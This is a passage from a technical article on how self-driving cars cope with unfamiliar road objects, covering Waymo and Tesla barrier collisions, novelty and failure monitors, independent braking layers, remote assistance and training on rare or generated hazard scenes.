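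Three other conditions had to hold. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road with no hard road edge around it on the map, it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. Waymo changed the software. It also added hard edges near such poles to its map, so the car no longer depends entirely on the damage score. The filing describes separate perception software and a map, so this was not a purely end-to-end system. Utility poles are familiar objects, but a pole inside the drivable area may have been unfamiliar. Waymo left the cause blank in its filing.

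Since sensors can't determine whether a bag is soft, a car can often do better by slowing gently while it keeps looking. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a bag 60 metres ahead. An ordinary stop from that speed takes about 34 metres, so if the car keeps its speed, it has 1.9 seconds to decide whether to stop. If it slows at 1.5 metres per second squared, it has 5.7 seconds and can get within five metres of the bag before deciding. By then it is moving at about 19 km/h, and if the bag turns out to be empty, it has lost only a few seconds.

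This is probably the best general answer for a city street. On a motorway with a vehicle close behind, even moderate slowing is riskier, and the car may have to act on a poor estimate. The car also needs a signal that its estimate is uncertain, which methods for detecting unfamiliar input are meant to provide.

### Chains, gates and plastic posts

Driving over a bag is harmless if the bag is soft, but the harm of driving through a barrier also depends on what is behind the barrier. A thin chain, for example, may do little damage to a car but close off an area where people are walking.

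In May 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo after reports of collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. The agency said several of the collisions were with "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would be expected to avoid (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

In 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. This wording does not specify whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected them but failed to respond.

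Both are plausible. A chain is hard to detect even with lidar. Beams a tenth of a degree apart are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so many would pass above or below a thin chain. A gate has a much larger surface, so a failure to respond seems more likely there. Waymo doesn't say that its training data lacked such barriers, so unfamiliarity is only a guess. The software was the same generation as in the pole crash and had a separate perception system, so these collisions are not direct evidence about end-to-end models either.

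Waymo finished installing new software in December 2024 and said the update had significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025, citing this recall and the one for utility poles. Road closures continued to cause problems on freeways, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars driving at speed in construction zones there.

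A driverless Tesla Model Y hit a more conspicuous barrier in Austin, Texas, in August 2026. A passenger filmed the car at a junction where plastic posts marked off an extension of the kerb. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* reports that it crept forward, backed up and crept forward again before driving through the posts and continuing its journey. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* gives a slightly different account, in which the car first turned into the closed-off corner, sat there for several seconds and then tried to squeeze out between two posts.

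In either version, the car reacted to something in front of it before driving on. Monitor's *Teslin Robotaxi zapeljal skozi cestno zaporo* (2026), a Slovenian report, cites unnamed experts who think the cause was probably decision-making and a lack of detailed maps, not perception. That seems more likely, although a car might also stop repeatedly because it detected the posts only intermittently. 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi在美国撞穿路障后继续行驶* (2026), a Chinese report, notes that the video can't show why the car drove on or whether a remote operator intervened. If an operator told the car to proceed, the model didn't make that decision.

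None of these four reports establishes that the software was end-to-end. They also offer little evidence that the collisions happened because the posts were unfamiliar. Street-level images show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024, so Tesla's cars had more than two years to record them, though nobody outside the company knows whether such recordings entered the training data. Uber's records include an older collision of the same kind, in which a test car hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane.

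Weeks before the Austin video appeared, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the robotaxis had covered more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a notable incident. Hitting plastic posts at walking pace may not count as notable if judged only by the damage, but the city put the posts there to keep cars away from pedestrians. The simple braking rule does not account for that purpose, because it is based only on whether an object is solid. Under that rule, hitting the posts might even be the right choice for a car stuck in a junction, since they bend and waiting holds up traffic.

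## Can a model tell that it is facing something unfamiliar?

A driving model outputs a path no matter how strange the camera image is, so a car needs a separate warning signal to respond cautiously to unfamiliar objects. Engineers can compare the plans of several trained models, measure how far a scene lies from the training data, test whether a second network can rebuild the image, or ask a language model whether something looks odd. Each method detects some unfamiliar scenes, but in the most direct test on an end-to-end planner, novelty was almost useless for predicting when the planner would make a mistake.

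### Disagreement among several models

If engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights, the recordings push all the copies towards similar plans in familiar scenes. Nothing forces them to agree in an unfamiliar scene, so a wide spread of plans is a sign of novelty. Suppose five models each plan how far the car will travel in the next three seconds (the numbers are invented), and the obstacle, if there is one, is 20 metres ahead. The spread is

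variance = (1/5) Σ (dᵢ − mean)²

where dᵢ is the distance that model i plans.

| Scene | Planned distances (m) | Mean (m) | Variance (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 30, 31, 29, 30, 30 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Obstacle, models disagree | 30, 28, 12, 31, 9 | 22 | 90 |
| Obstacle, models agree | 31, 30, 30, 29, 30 | 30 | 0.4 |

An alarm set at a variance of 10 goes off in the second scene but not in the third, where all five models plan to drive through the obstacle. Shared training data makes that outcome more likely. For example, if all five learned to set their speed from the car's recent speed, none would change its plan because of a crocodile in the lane.

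Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) ran an influential early test for driving in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They used an ensemble of models, each of which estimates the probability q that an expert would have driven a candidate path in a given scene. The variance of log q across the models is the alarm signal. The planner also uses these log q scores to choose a path, and its most cautious version picks the path whose worst score from any model is highest. For example, if four models score "drive on" at −1 and the fifth scores it at −20, while all five score "slow down" at −4, the worst scores are −20 and −4, so the car slows. This caution depends on at least one model scoring "drive on" much lower than the others do.

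They trained the models in one CARLA town and tested them on road shapes that the town lacks:

| Method | Success, unusual turns | Success, hills | Success, roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

For each method, they also collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and checked the signal four seconds before the crash. Disagreement between models gave a useful warning, but a single model's own probability did not. The results are encouraging, but the unfamiliar element was the shape of the road rather than an object on it, and even the best version failed on most roundabouts.

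Later evidence is mixed. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) measures uncertainty as the spread in one network's outputs when it is run repeatedly with different units switched off at random. Across 113,000 simulated driving episodes, the failure rate rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth to 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found almost the opposite with three models that predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. When the floor became slippery, the error in the predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement between the models fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change of lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any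 change in friction.

The two results are consistent if disagreement measures how difficult a scene is rather than how new it is, which is how Khan and Šiljak interpret their data. Their models received the pusher's velocity as an input but not the block's response to earlier pushes, so the slippery floor did not make their predictions diverge. Adding more models would not help. The experiment used a robot and no new objects, but its models are similar enough to planners that rely on the vehicle's own speed to raise concern about those planners.

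### Distance from the training data

A second kind of alarm compares the current scene with stored ones. A network turns each image, or a text description of it, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The simplest score that Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* is

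score = − max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

where e is the embedding of the current scene and the eᵢ are those of past, uneventful driving. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two. With stored embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a new scene at (0.6, 0.8) has cosines of 0.6 and 0.96, so its score is −0.96. A scene at (0, 1) has cosines of 0 and 0.6 and scores −0.6, which is less familiar. The alarm threshold is usually a percentile of the scores of normal scenes. At the 95th percentile, 5% of normal scenes trigger the alarm by design.

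Sinha and colleagues tested several monitors on CARLA scenes modelled on documented failures, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. The monitors used models including Mistral, a language model; CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions; and GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

| Monitor | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
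|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | Correct text list of the objects | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, stored scenes from other routes | Image | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning before it answers | Image | 89% | 10% |
| Feature distance in the car's object detector | Image | 40% | 13% |

Mistral's result overstates how well it would work in a real car, because the simulator supplied the list of objects and a real car would have to detect the billboard first. CLIP's false alarms rose to 57% when the stored scenes came only from routes without anomalies, because ordinary streets that looked different from those scenes then counted as novel. A car entering a new neighbourhood would have this problem constantly.

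Reconstruction error works without stored scenes. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image into a small code and rebuilds it. Engineers train it on ordinary driving, in the hope that it will rebuild unfamiliar images badly. The score is the average squared difference between the n original pixels xᵢ and the rebuilt ones x̂ᵢ:

error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists autoencoder reconstruction error among the established ways to predict misbehaviour in driving systems. Averaging the error over the whole image makes small objects hard to detect. Suppose a crocodile fills 1% of the image and has an error of 0.09, against 0.01 everywhere else. The average is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0108, only 8% above normal, and rain might well raise it more. A capable autoencoder may also reconstruct a crocodile quite well from edges and textures it learned elsewhere.

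### Marking the unfamiliar part of the image

Perception researchers avoid this dilution by scoring each pixel separately. Lost and Found, a collection of street images, contains small obstacles on the road, such as lost cargo. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a later benchmark, has one set of images with unusual objects anywhere in the scene and another with obstacles on the road ahead. In both Lost and Found and SegmentMeIfYouCan, a model must mark the pixels that belong to something unknown.

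The method that Schmidt and colleagues use for new objects gives each pixel an amount of evidence κ for each of K known classes, and defines its uncertainty as

u = K / (κ₁ + … + κ_K)

With three classes, a clear piece of road might have evidence of 28, 1 and 1, so u = 3/30 = 0.1. A pixel on a crocodile might have 1.2, 1 and 0.8, so u = 3/3 = 1. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities would still give one class the highest probability for the crocodile, but u also measures how little evidence there is for any of them.

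These benchmarks typically report the share of normal pixels a method marks by mistake when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Even a low rate can mean many errors. If an image has 2 million pixels and the obstacle covers 1,000, a false alarm rate of 1% marks about 20,000 normal pixels along with 950 correct ones. Software can filter out most errors scattered along kerbs and rooftops, but a solid patch of them on the road could make the car brake.

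A good score on such a benchmark also doesn't guarantee a good result on a truly new object. Schmidt and colleagues note that methods built on one popular segmentation network mostly rely on training with examples of unknown objects. They also added artificial fog to Lost and Found, so that both the object and the whole image are unfamiliar, and they detect the two with separate branches. This seems sensible because a car should drive slowly everywhere in fog but only needs to steer around a lost crate, though neither branch checks the planner's output.

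### Asking a language model

A language model can use general knowledge that a distance score does not include, such as the fact that traffic lights on the back of a truck do not control traffic. In a text-only test about an air taxi, Sinha and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether an anomaly required a fallback. When it reasoned step by step, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the hazardous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

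GPT-4 was slow, taking 18.9 seconds on average in the hardware tests, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 260 metres. The system therefore runs the fast embedding check first and uses the language model only after an alarm. From the start, the controller plans several fallback paths that share their first steps, so that each remains possible until the language model's answer arrives. In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone reached the chosen landing place every time with this controller, compared with 15% of the time with one that looked for a fallback only after the danger was confirmed.

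Language models have become much faster since then. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) got a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to answer in about half a second, and they propose running it once or twice a second beside the main driving software. An object that appears just after one image may wait up to a second for the next, and the answer takes another half second. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time. The monitor is fast enough for a flooded street seen from a distance but too slow for a child who runs into the road. The speed came partly from compressing the model's weights, and in one compressed format its recall fell to 10.6%, so a monitor that worked in the laboratory could miss most of what it should detect after a routine change to make it fit in the car.

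### Unusual scenes and mishandled scenes

A planner can cope with a strange scene and fail in an ordinary one. Experiments described earlier supply examples of both.

| | Planner copes | Planner fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | Following a car in normal traffic | An ordinary pedestrian stands two seconds ahead |
| Unfamiliar objects | A playground slide reaches half a metre into a wide lane | Hay bales block the whole road |

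A perfect novelty alarm would go off in both scenes in the bottom row and in neither scene in the top row. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 scenes are unusual, and that the planner mishandles 20 of those and 50 of the ordinary ones. The alarm would catch 20 of the 70 failures, and 80 of its 100 warnings would be for scenes the planner handles correctly.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, measured how large this gap is for VAD, the planner that barely changed its plans when its cameras went blank. They compressed its internal features to 128 numbers, fitted a mixture of bell curves to the values from training scenes, and defined novelty as

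novelty = −log p(features)

where p is the fitted probability density. They then checked 5,119 nuScenes frames, of which 1,606 counted as failures because the plan was on average more than 2 metres from the human's or collided where the human's path did not. An AUC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Information used by the monitor | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Front-camera features | Novelty | 0.500 |
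| Internal map of the surroundings | Novelty | 0.526 |
| Internal planning signals | Trained on past failures | 0.844 |
| Car's motion, route command and planned path | Trained on past failures | 0.900 |
| All of the last two rows | Trained on past failures | 0.890 |

So novelty carried almost no information about failure, while a small network that received only the car's motion, its command and its plan predicted failure well. Most nuScenes frames show ordinary driving, so this was a weak test of novelty, and an unfamiliar object such as a crocodile might have given a very different result. The best monitor's score is also partly circular, because the monitor receives the planned path and the definition of failure depends on that path. When failure meant a plan that passed within a metre of another road user, whose position the monitor did not receive, its AUC fell to 0.703, and the planning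 signals scored about the same, at 0.705. None of these monitors predicted this kind of failure well, although it matters most for obstacles.

Novelty predicted errors better for a network that draws lane maps, with an AUC of 0.729. An unfamiliar scene may therefore predict perception errors better than planning errors. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats novelty detection as only one part of a run-time monitor, which must also check the sensors and the model's outputs.

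The alternative is to train the alarm on the planner's own failures. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran three planners on the 220 Bench2Drive routes and trained a small monitor to predict, from each planner's internal signals, whether a collision or traffic violation would follow within two seconds. The table uses a threshold at which less than 5% of safe frames trigger an alarm. The last column is calculated from the published averages, which count a missed failure as zero warning time.

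| Planner | AUC | Failures with a warning | Average warning, when there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 50% | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 73% | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 0.853 | 71% | 1.7 s |

A warning of 1.4 seconds would let a car at 50 km/h stop by braking at about 5 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible. However, the monitor would also raise false alarms during up to 5% of safe driving, or three minutes in every hour, and the earlier arithmetic on false alarms applies here too. The thresholds in this table were also derived from the test routes. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the monitor detected only 44% of DriveTransformer's failures, while a simpler one that detects abrupt changes between successive plans caught 60%.

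Liang and colleagues find that a planner's internal signals are useful, while Advani and colleagues find that they add nothing to what the plan and the car's motion already reveal. Only the first experiment is closed-loop, but the second makes a more demanding comparison because it adds the internal signals to a strong monitor and checks whether the monitor improves. In both experiments the monitor learns from failures that have already happened, and it has not been tested on failures caused by a kind of object absent from its own training.

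*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) directly checks whether the car's action suits the scene. A vision-language model receives a video that stops before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. A fixed rule then compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, the method caught 77% of inappropriate actions, compared with 54% when the model judged the video in one step, but false alarms rose from 7% to 12%. Because the comparison uses the car's actual motion, it detects mistakes only after they begin. To prevent them, the method would have to judge the planned path.

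*Drive the Thoughts* describes a narrower check of whether a VLA's path matches the manoeuvre in its written reasoning. This could catch a model like Alpamayo when its reasoning includes a stop but its path continues. If neither the reasoning nor the path accounts for the crocodile, the two agree and the check passes.

### A braking layer that does not depend on the planner

A car can also do without any measure of novelty and simply check whether the planned path hits something. For a stationary obstacle, a basic rule is to brake when the free distance falls below

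v · t + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the braking strength. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the result is about 20 metres. The rule needs a distance and a speed but no name for the obstacle, and it works even if five out of five models plan to drive on. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of distance rules, extends this idea to moving traffic.

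The best-documented recent test is by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*. Their software predicts where the car and everything around it will be over the next three seconds, with safety margins that grow over time. If predicted collisions persist across several frames, it takes control from the planner, and it hands control back only after a run of safe plans. While in control, it can steer around static obstacles and sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following traffic:

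acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v₀ is the desired speed, s is the gap to the obstacle, and s* is a desired gap that grows with the closing speed. With the published settings, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at its desired speed of 10 metres per second would brake at 2.7 metres per second squared from 20 metres away and at 10.7 from 10 metres away. A passenger car can't normally brake at 10.7 metres per second squared on a dry road, so a real car would have to start braking earlier.

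| Planner | Success alone | With the added layer | With the layer and exact object positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% |

The layer cut collisions per kilometre roughly in half and helped most where braking alone was enough to avoid a collision. On the Bench2Drive routes, UniAD's success rate in emergency-braking scenarios rose from 20% to 65%. In the overtaking scenarios, TCP and VAD didn't improve until the layer received exact positions from the simulator, which suggests that its camera-based perception often failed to locate the obstacle accurately enough to drive around it.

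The layer's main weakness with unfamiliar objects is that it still depends on learned perception, even though it is independent of the planner. Its formal safety guarantee assumes that perception is accurate. If the network that maps the surroundings has never seen a crocodile, the layer may classify a path straight through one as safe. Feeding the rule with lidar or radar distances would remove much of this dependence, but the car would then brake for some empty bags. Even with exact positions, all three planners still had about four collisions per kilometre. The scenarios are deliberately dangerous, but a layer that takes over late also can't recover from every bad position the planner has driven into.

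### Stopping and asking for help

As with the plastic bag, a car can often respond to an alarm by slowing down first. If the problem can wait, such as an unclear road closure, the car can stop and ask a remote worker. The worker can't help with a hazard two seconds away, and may give the wrong answer, as happened with the school bus in Austin.

Another limit is the number of requests that remote workers can handle at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and stopped Waymo cars blocked streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that so many requests came at once that the answers were late. Each request was reasonable in itself, but a power cut, unlike a bag on the road, triggers requests from hundreds of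 cars at the same time.

In an invented example, a team can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receives 20. If a power cut raises this to 100, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 20 minutes. A company that sizes its team by the average rate of alarms will therefore have too few people when its cars are most likely to be in the way of other vehicles, possibly including fire engines.

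A storm on 18 November 2026 caused similar trouble. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of the company's cars caused traffic jams that day and that Waymo temporarily paused its service in the city. The car on Oak Street was right not to drive into water of unknown depth, where it might have stalled or floated, but it stopped in the wrong place. The drone controller of Sinha and colleagues avoids this problem by planning towards safe places chosen in advance. A car could do the same with side streets and parking bays, if it starts looking for one while it can still reach it.

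## Can different training data close the gap?

Warning signals and braking layers leave the driving model unchanged. Developers have also tried to give the model the experience it lacks by collecting rare events from fleets, generating them artificially, starting from networks pretrained on images and text, and rewarding safe driving through reinforcement learning. The most informative experiment so far combined generated hazards with a simple braking formula and needed only 276 training steps.

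### Collecting rare events from a fleet

Recordings from real cars show both a hazard and a driver's response to it, but the useful ones are scarce. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recordings of rare events from Waymo's cars. To show how rare such events are, they searched logs covering 6.39 million miles. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

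One of the dataset's eleven categories covers animals, debris and damaged or flooded roads. But the search may miss some of the most unfamiliar objects, because its rules use labels from automatic detection and tracking. An animal that the detector missed may not trigger them. The researchers also used Google's Gemini model to search for certain rare objects, but someone has to think of an object before searching for it.

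Human raters scored three possible paths in each test scene from 0 to 10. A model's path receives the rating r of a nearby rated path if the distance d between them is within a tolerance τ. Beyond that, the score falls quickly:

score = r × 0.1^(d/τ − 1)

No path scores below 4. For example, a path one and a half tolerances away from a path rated 10 would get 3.2, which is raised to 4.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a simplified planner by training it further on recordings of these rare events. Its average score rose only from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding more cameras then raised it by the same amount. The average covers everything from roadworks to cyclists, so the gain on unfamiliar objects could be larger. The training set was also small, with 2,037 recordings, and Waymo has far more data than it released.

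The test may also be easier than it looks, because the raters chose a frame in which the recorded car had already begun to react. The models receive the car's past motion, so a model that relies on its own speed gets a hint that something is wrong.

### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes another source of rare scenes, a system that generates both camera images and lidar data. The system builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind network that generates interactive 3D environments. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, the system can generate situations that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. The published examples include an elephant, a lion, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

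Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses simulated worlds from Genie 3 to train on rare scenarios. Waymo gives no figures for how much this improves its driving. The realism of the lidar data for a generated elephant is also hard to check, because the fleet has probably recorded few real elephants for comparison.

Engineers control the scenes with text prompts, among other tools, so they still have to think of including the elephant. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, built for both training and testing, that has the same limitation. The simulator creates objects from text and places them in reconstructed streets, and its first release has 300 scenarios of eight types. Such tools make it much easier to create a scene once someone has thought of it.

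A generated scene also lacks a human driver to imitate. Someone must either calculate what the car should have done or let the model try different paths and score the results.

### Calculating a way out

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) calculates a safe response for every hazard it creates. It turns a nuScenes recording into a 3D model with movable vehicles. A search program then finds a route that would make another vehicle hit the ego vehicle, and a path on which the ego vehicle swerves or brakes in time. The method renders the result as camera images and discards scenes with visible flaws.

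The researchers made 188 usable scenarios from 53 recordings. They fine-tuned two planners on 100 of these, mixed with 100 ordinary scenes, and left the perception parts unchanged. One of the planners, SparseDrive, bases its path on a fixed set of 18 typical paths, and the researchers added nine evasive ones to this set. They then tested both planners in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs streets by a different method, with 2,000 runs per version. The table shows how often the planners collided.

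| Planner | Head-on threats | Stationary vehicles | Threats from the side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, fine-tuned | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, extra paths but no training | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, extra paths and fine-tuned | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

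SparseDrive's collision rate fell by nearly half. The extra paths alone can't explain this, because on their own they raised it slightly. UniAD barely improved overall, although it had learned to reproduce the calculated responses well. On 20 generated scenarios kept out of training, its error at three seconds fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the ready-made evasive paths helped SparseDrive, but they did not test this.

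The size of SparseDrive's improvement is uncertain. The reported results come from the version after two of the five passes through the training data, which performed best in closed-loop tests. If that version was chosen using the same simulator runs, the reported improvement is somewhat inflated. SparseDrive also became less accurate in ordinary driving, where its error at three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

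In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) designed scenes to target a particular planner's weaknesses. They copied the part of the planner that chooses the path and gave the copy the exact positions of other vehicles instead of images. This let them calculate, without rendering a video for every attempt, which movements of another vehicle would most likely cause a crash. They rejected scenes with no safe escape and rendered only 50 per planner.

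Fine-tuning on these scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Ordinary driving changed little. SparseDrive's 28.0% before fine-tuning is almost the same as the 28.2% that Theocharous and colleagues reported after fine-tuning. The two groups must have run the planner or the test differently, so the change within each study is more informative than the absolute rates.

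The scenes did not transfer equally well between planners. When Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on the scenes made for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell only to 30.8%. Developers may therefore need to generate new scenes whenever they change the planner.

*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain, but from a stricter comparison. Planners were fine-tuned on generated hazard scenarios, which took only 112 seconds each to produce, and compared with copies fine-tuned on rendered versions of the original scenes, so both had extra training on artificial images. The planners trained on hazards had open-loop collision rates 8.6% to 12.5% lower than the copies. The other two studies compared their fine-tuned planners with the original, which had no extra training, so they may overstate the benefit of the hazards themselves. Extra training probably doesn't explain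 all of their gains, though, since Seyam and colleagues' scenes also beat three other kinds of generated data.

All three generators create threats from other vehicles, which are familiar objects. Their results are evidence that training can supply missing situations and behaviours, but not that it prepares a planner for an unfamiliar object such as a crocodile.

### Teaching ReCogDrive to brake

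Theodoridis and colleagues did study unfamiliar objects. They tested whether ReCogDrive, which had barely reacted to the hazards in their benchmark, could learn to brake for them. They started with the version trained by imitation, before reinforcement learning.

They took 1,957 scenes from NAVSIM's training recordings and inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the ego vehicle's path. For each scene, they inserted each object at two of the four warning times used in the benchmark (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds), which gave

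1,957 × 3 × 2 = 11,742 hazardous scenes

A model trained only on these scenes could learn to brake whenever an image shows traces of editing. To prevent this, the researchers made a harmless version of each scene, with the same kind of object about 4 metres to the side of the car's path. The pedestrian who had crossed the road now walked parallel to it. The correct answer for the harmless versions was the path the human driver had taken, so the model had to learn where the object was, not just that the image contained one. Adding these versions brought the total to 23,484 edited scenes.

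In the hazardous scenes, the human had driven straight through the spot where the object now stood. The researchers therefore calculated a new target that follows the same route but brakes at a constant rate

a = v² / (2s), up to a maximum of 8 m/s²

where v is the car's speed and s is the distance to a stopping point one metre before the object. At 10 metres per second with 10 metres to stop, the rate is

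a = 10² / (2 × 10) = 5 m/s²

and the car stops after 10 / 5 = 2 seconds. Its distance after t seconds is 10t − 2.5t², so the target points at half-second intervals are 4.4, 7.5, 9.4 and 10 metres ahead. All later points stay at 10 metres.

With only 5 metres to stop, the formula gives 10 m/s², which is above the maximum of 8 m/s². Even braking at the maximum, the car would hit the object 6 metres ahead, but at 2 m/s instead of 10 m/s. The researchers kept such scenes because they teach the model to slow down as much as it can.

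They trained only the part that produces the path and left the vision-language network unchanged. They also mixed in 11,742 unedited scenes per pass to preserve ordinary driving. Training took three passes, for a total of 276 steps of 384 scenes each. The table shows the results, averaged over the four warning times where these apply.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain, inserted people and cars | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
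| Safety gain, inserted animals | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| NAVSIM score for ordinary driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The animals were a camel, a horse, a cow, a roe deer and a sheep, and this training had included no animals. The tests with real vehicles used the same unedited images and altered speeds as the benchmark's realism check, so traces of editing can't explain that improvement. In the original scenes, the model planned to cover at least 20% less distance than before in only 0.9% of cases, so it didn't simply become slow.

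This is strong evidence that a little targeted training can produce a reaction the model lacked, but weaker evidence that the model is safe. Almost none of its plans would have avoided the inserted people and cars by luck, so a gain of 41.4 points means more than half of the plans were still unsafe. Braking could have prevented nearly all of those collisions, and the exceptions were at the shortest warning time.

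The model produced safe plans in 54.2% of cases with real vehicles, which is better than it looks because even perfect braking would have done so in only about 75%. These vehicles were at least 5 metres ahead. When a collision is half a second away, stopping within a distance d requires a deceleration of d / (2 × 0.5²) = 2d, or at least 10 m/s², so braking could not prevent any of the collisions at that warning time.

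All of these tests are open-loop, and the check on ordinary scenes doesn't measure how often the trained model brakes for a harmless object beside the road, because those scenes had no inserted objects.

### Why reinforcement learning had little to reinforce

Reinforcement learning might seem the obvious way to use hazardous scenes, since it needs only a score for each path and not a correct answer. ReCogDrive's developers had used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each scene, the model samples a group of paths, and the training program compares the reward rᵢ of each path with the rest of the group:

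advantage = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes paths with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four paths receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the last has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four hit the pedestrian and receive 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scene.

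Theodoridis and colleagues checked how often this would happen in 300 hazardous scenes with warnings of 1.5 or 2 seconds:

| Paths sampled per scene | Scenes that would change the model | Scenes that would reinforce a safe path |
|---|---|---|
| 8, as in ReCogDrive's training | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 19.7% | 1.0% |
| 32 | 26.3% | 1.3% |

For stationary cars, both figures were zero at every group size. For the other two objects, rewards often differed even without a safe path, because NAVSIM scores a plan by simulating how the car would follow it. It sometimes rewarded a plan that led into the pedestrian because the simulated car missed or only grazed them. Training on those scenes could therefore have reinforced unsafe plans.

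Reinforcement learning can make the model brake more often only if it already brakes occasionally. Sampling many more paths would help only slowly. If one path in 1,000 is safe (an invented figure), a group of 32 contains a safe path about 3% of the time.

A human expert can supply the first examples of how to respond. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) has an expert take control when the model gets into trouble, trains the model on the recorded takeovers, and then applies reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the same scenes. The expert prevents accidents and shows the model a response that it might never have sampled. The expert must still be present when the rare event happens, whether in a simulator or on a road.

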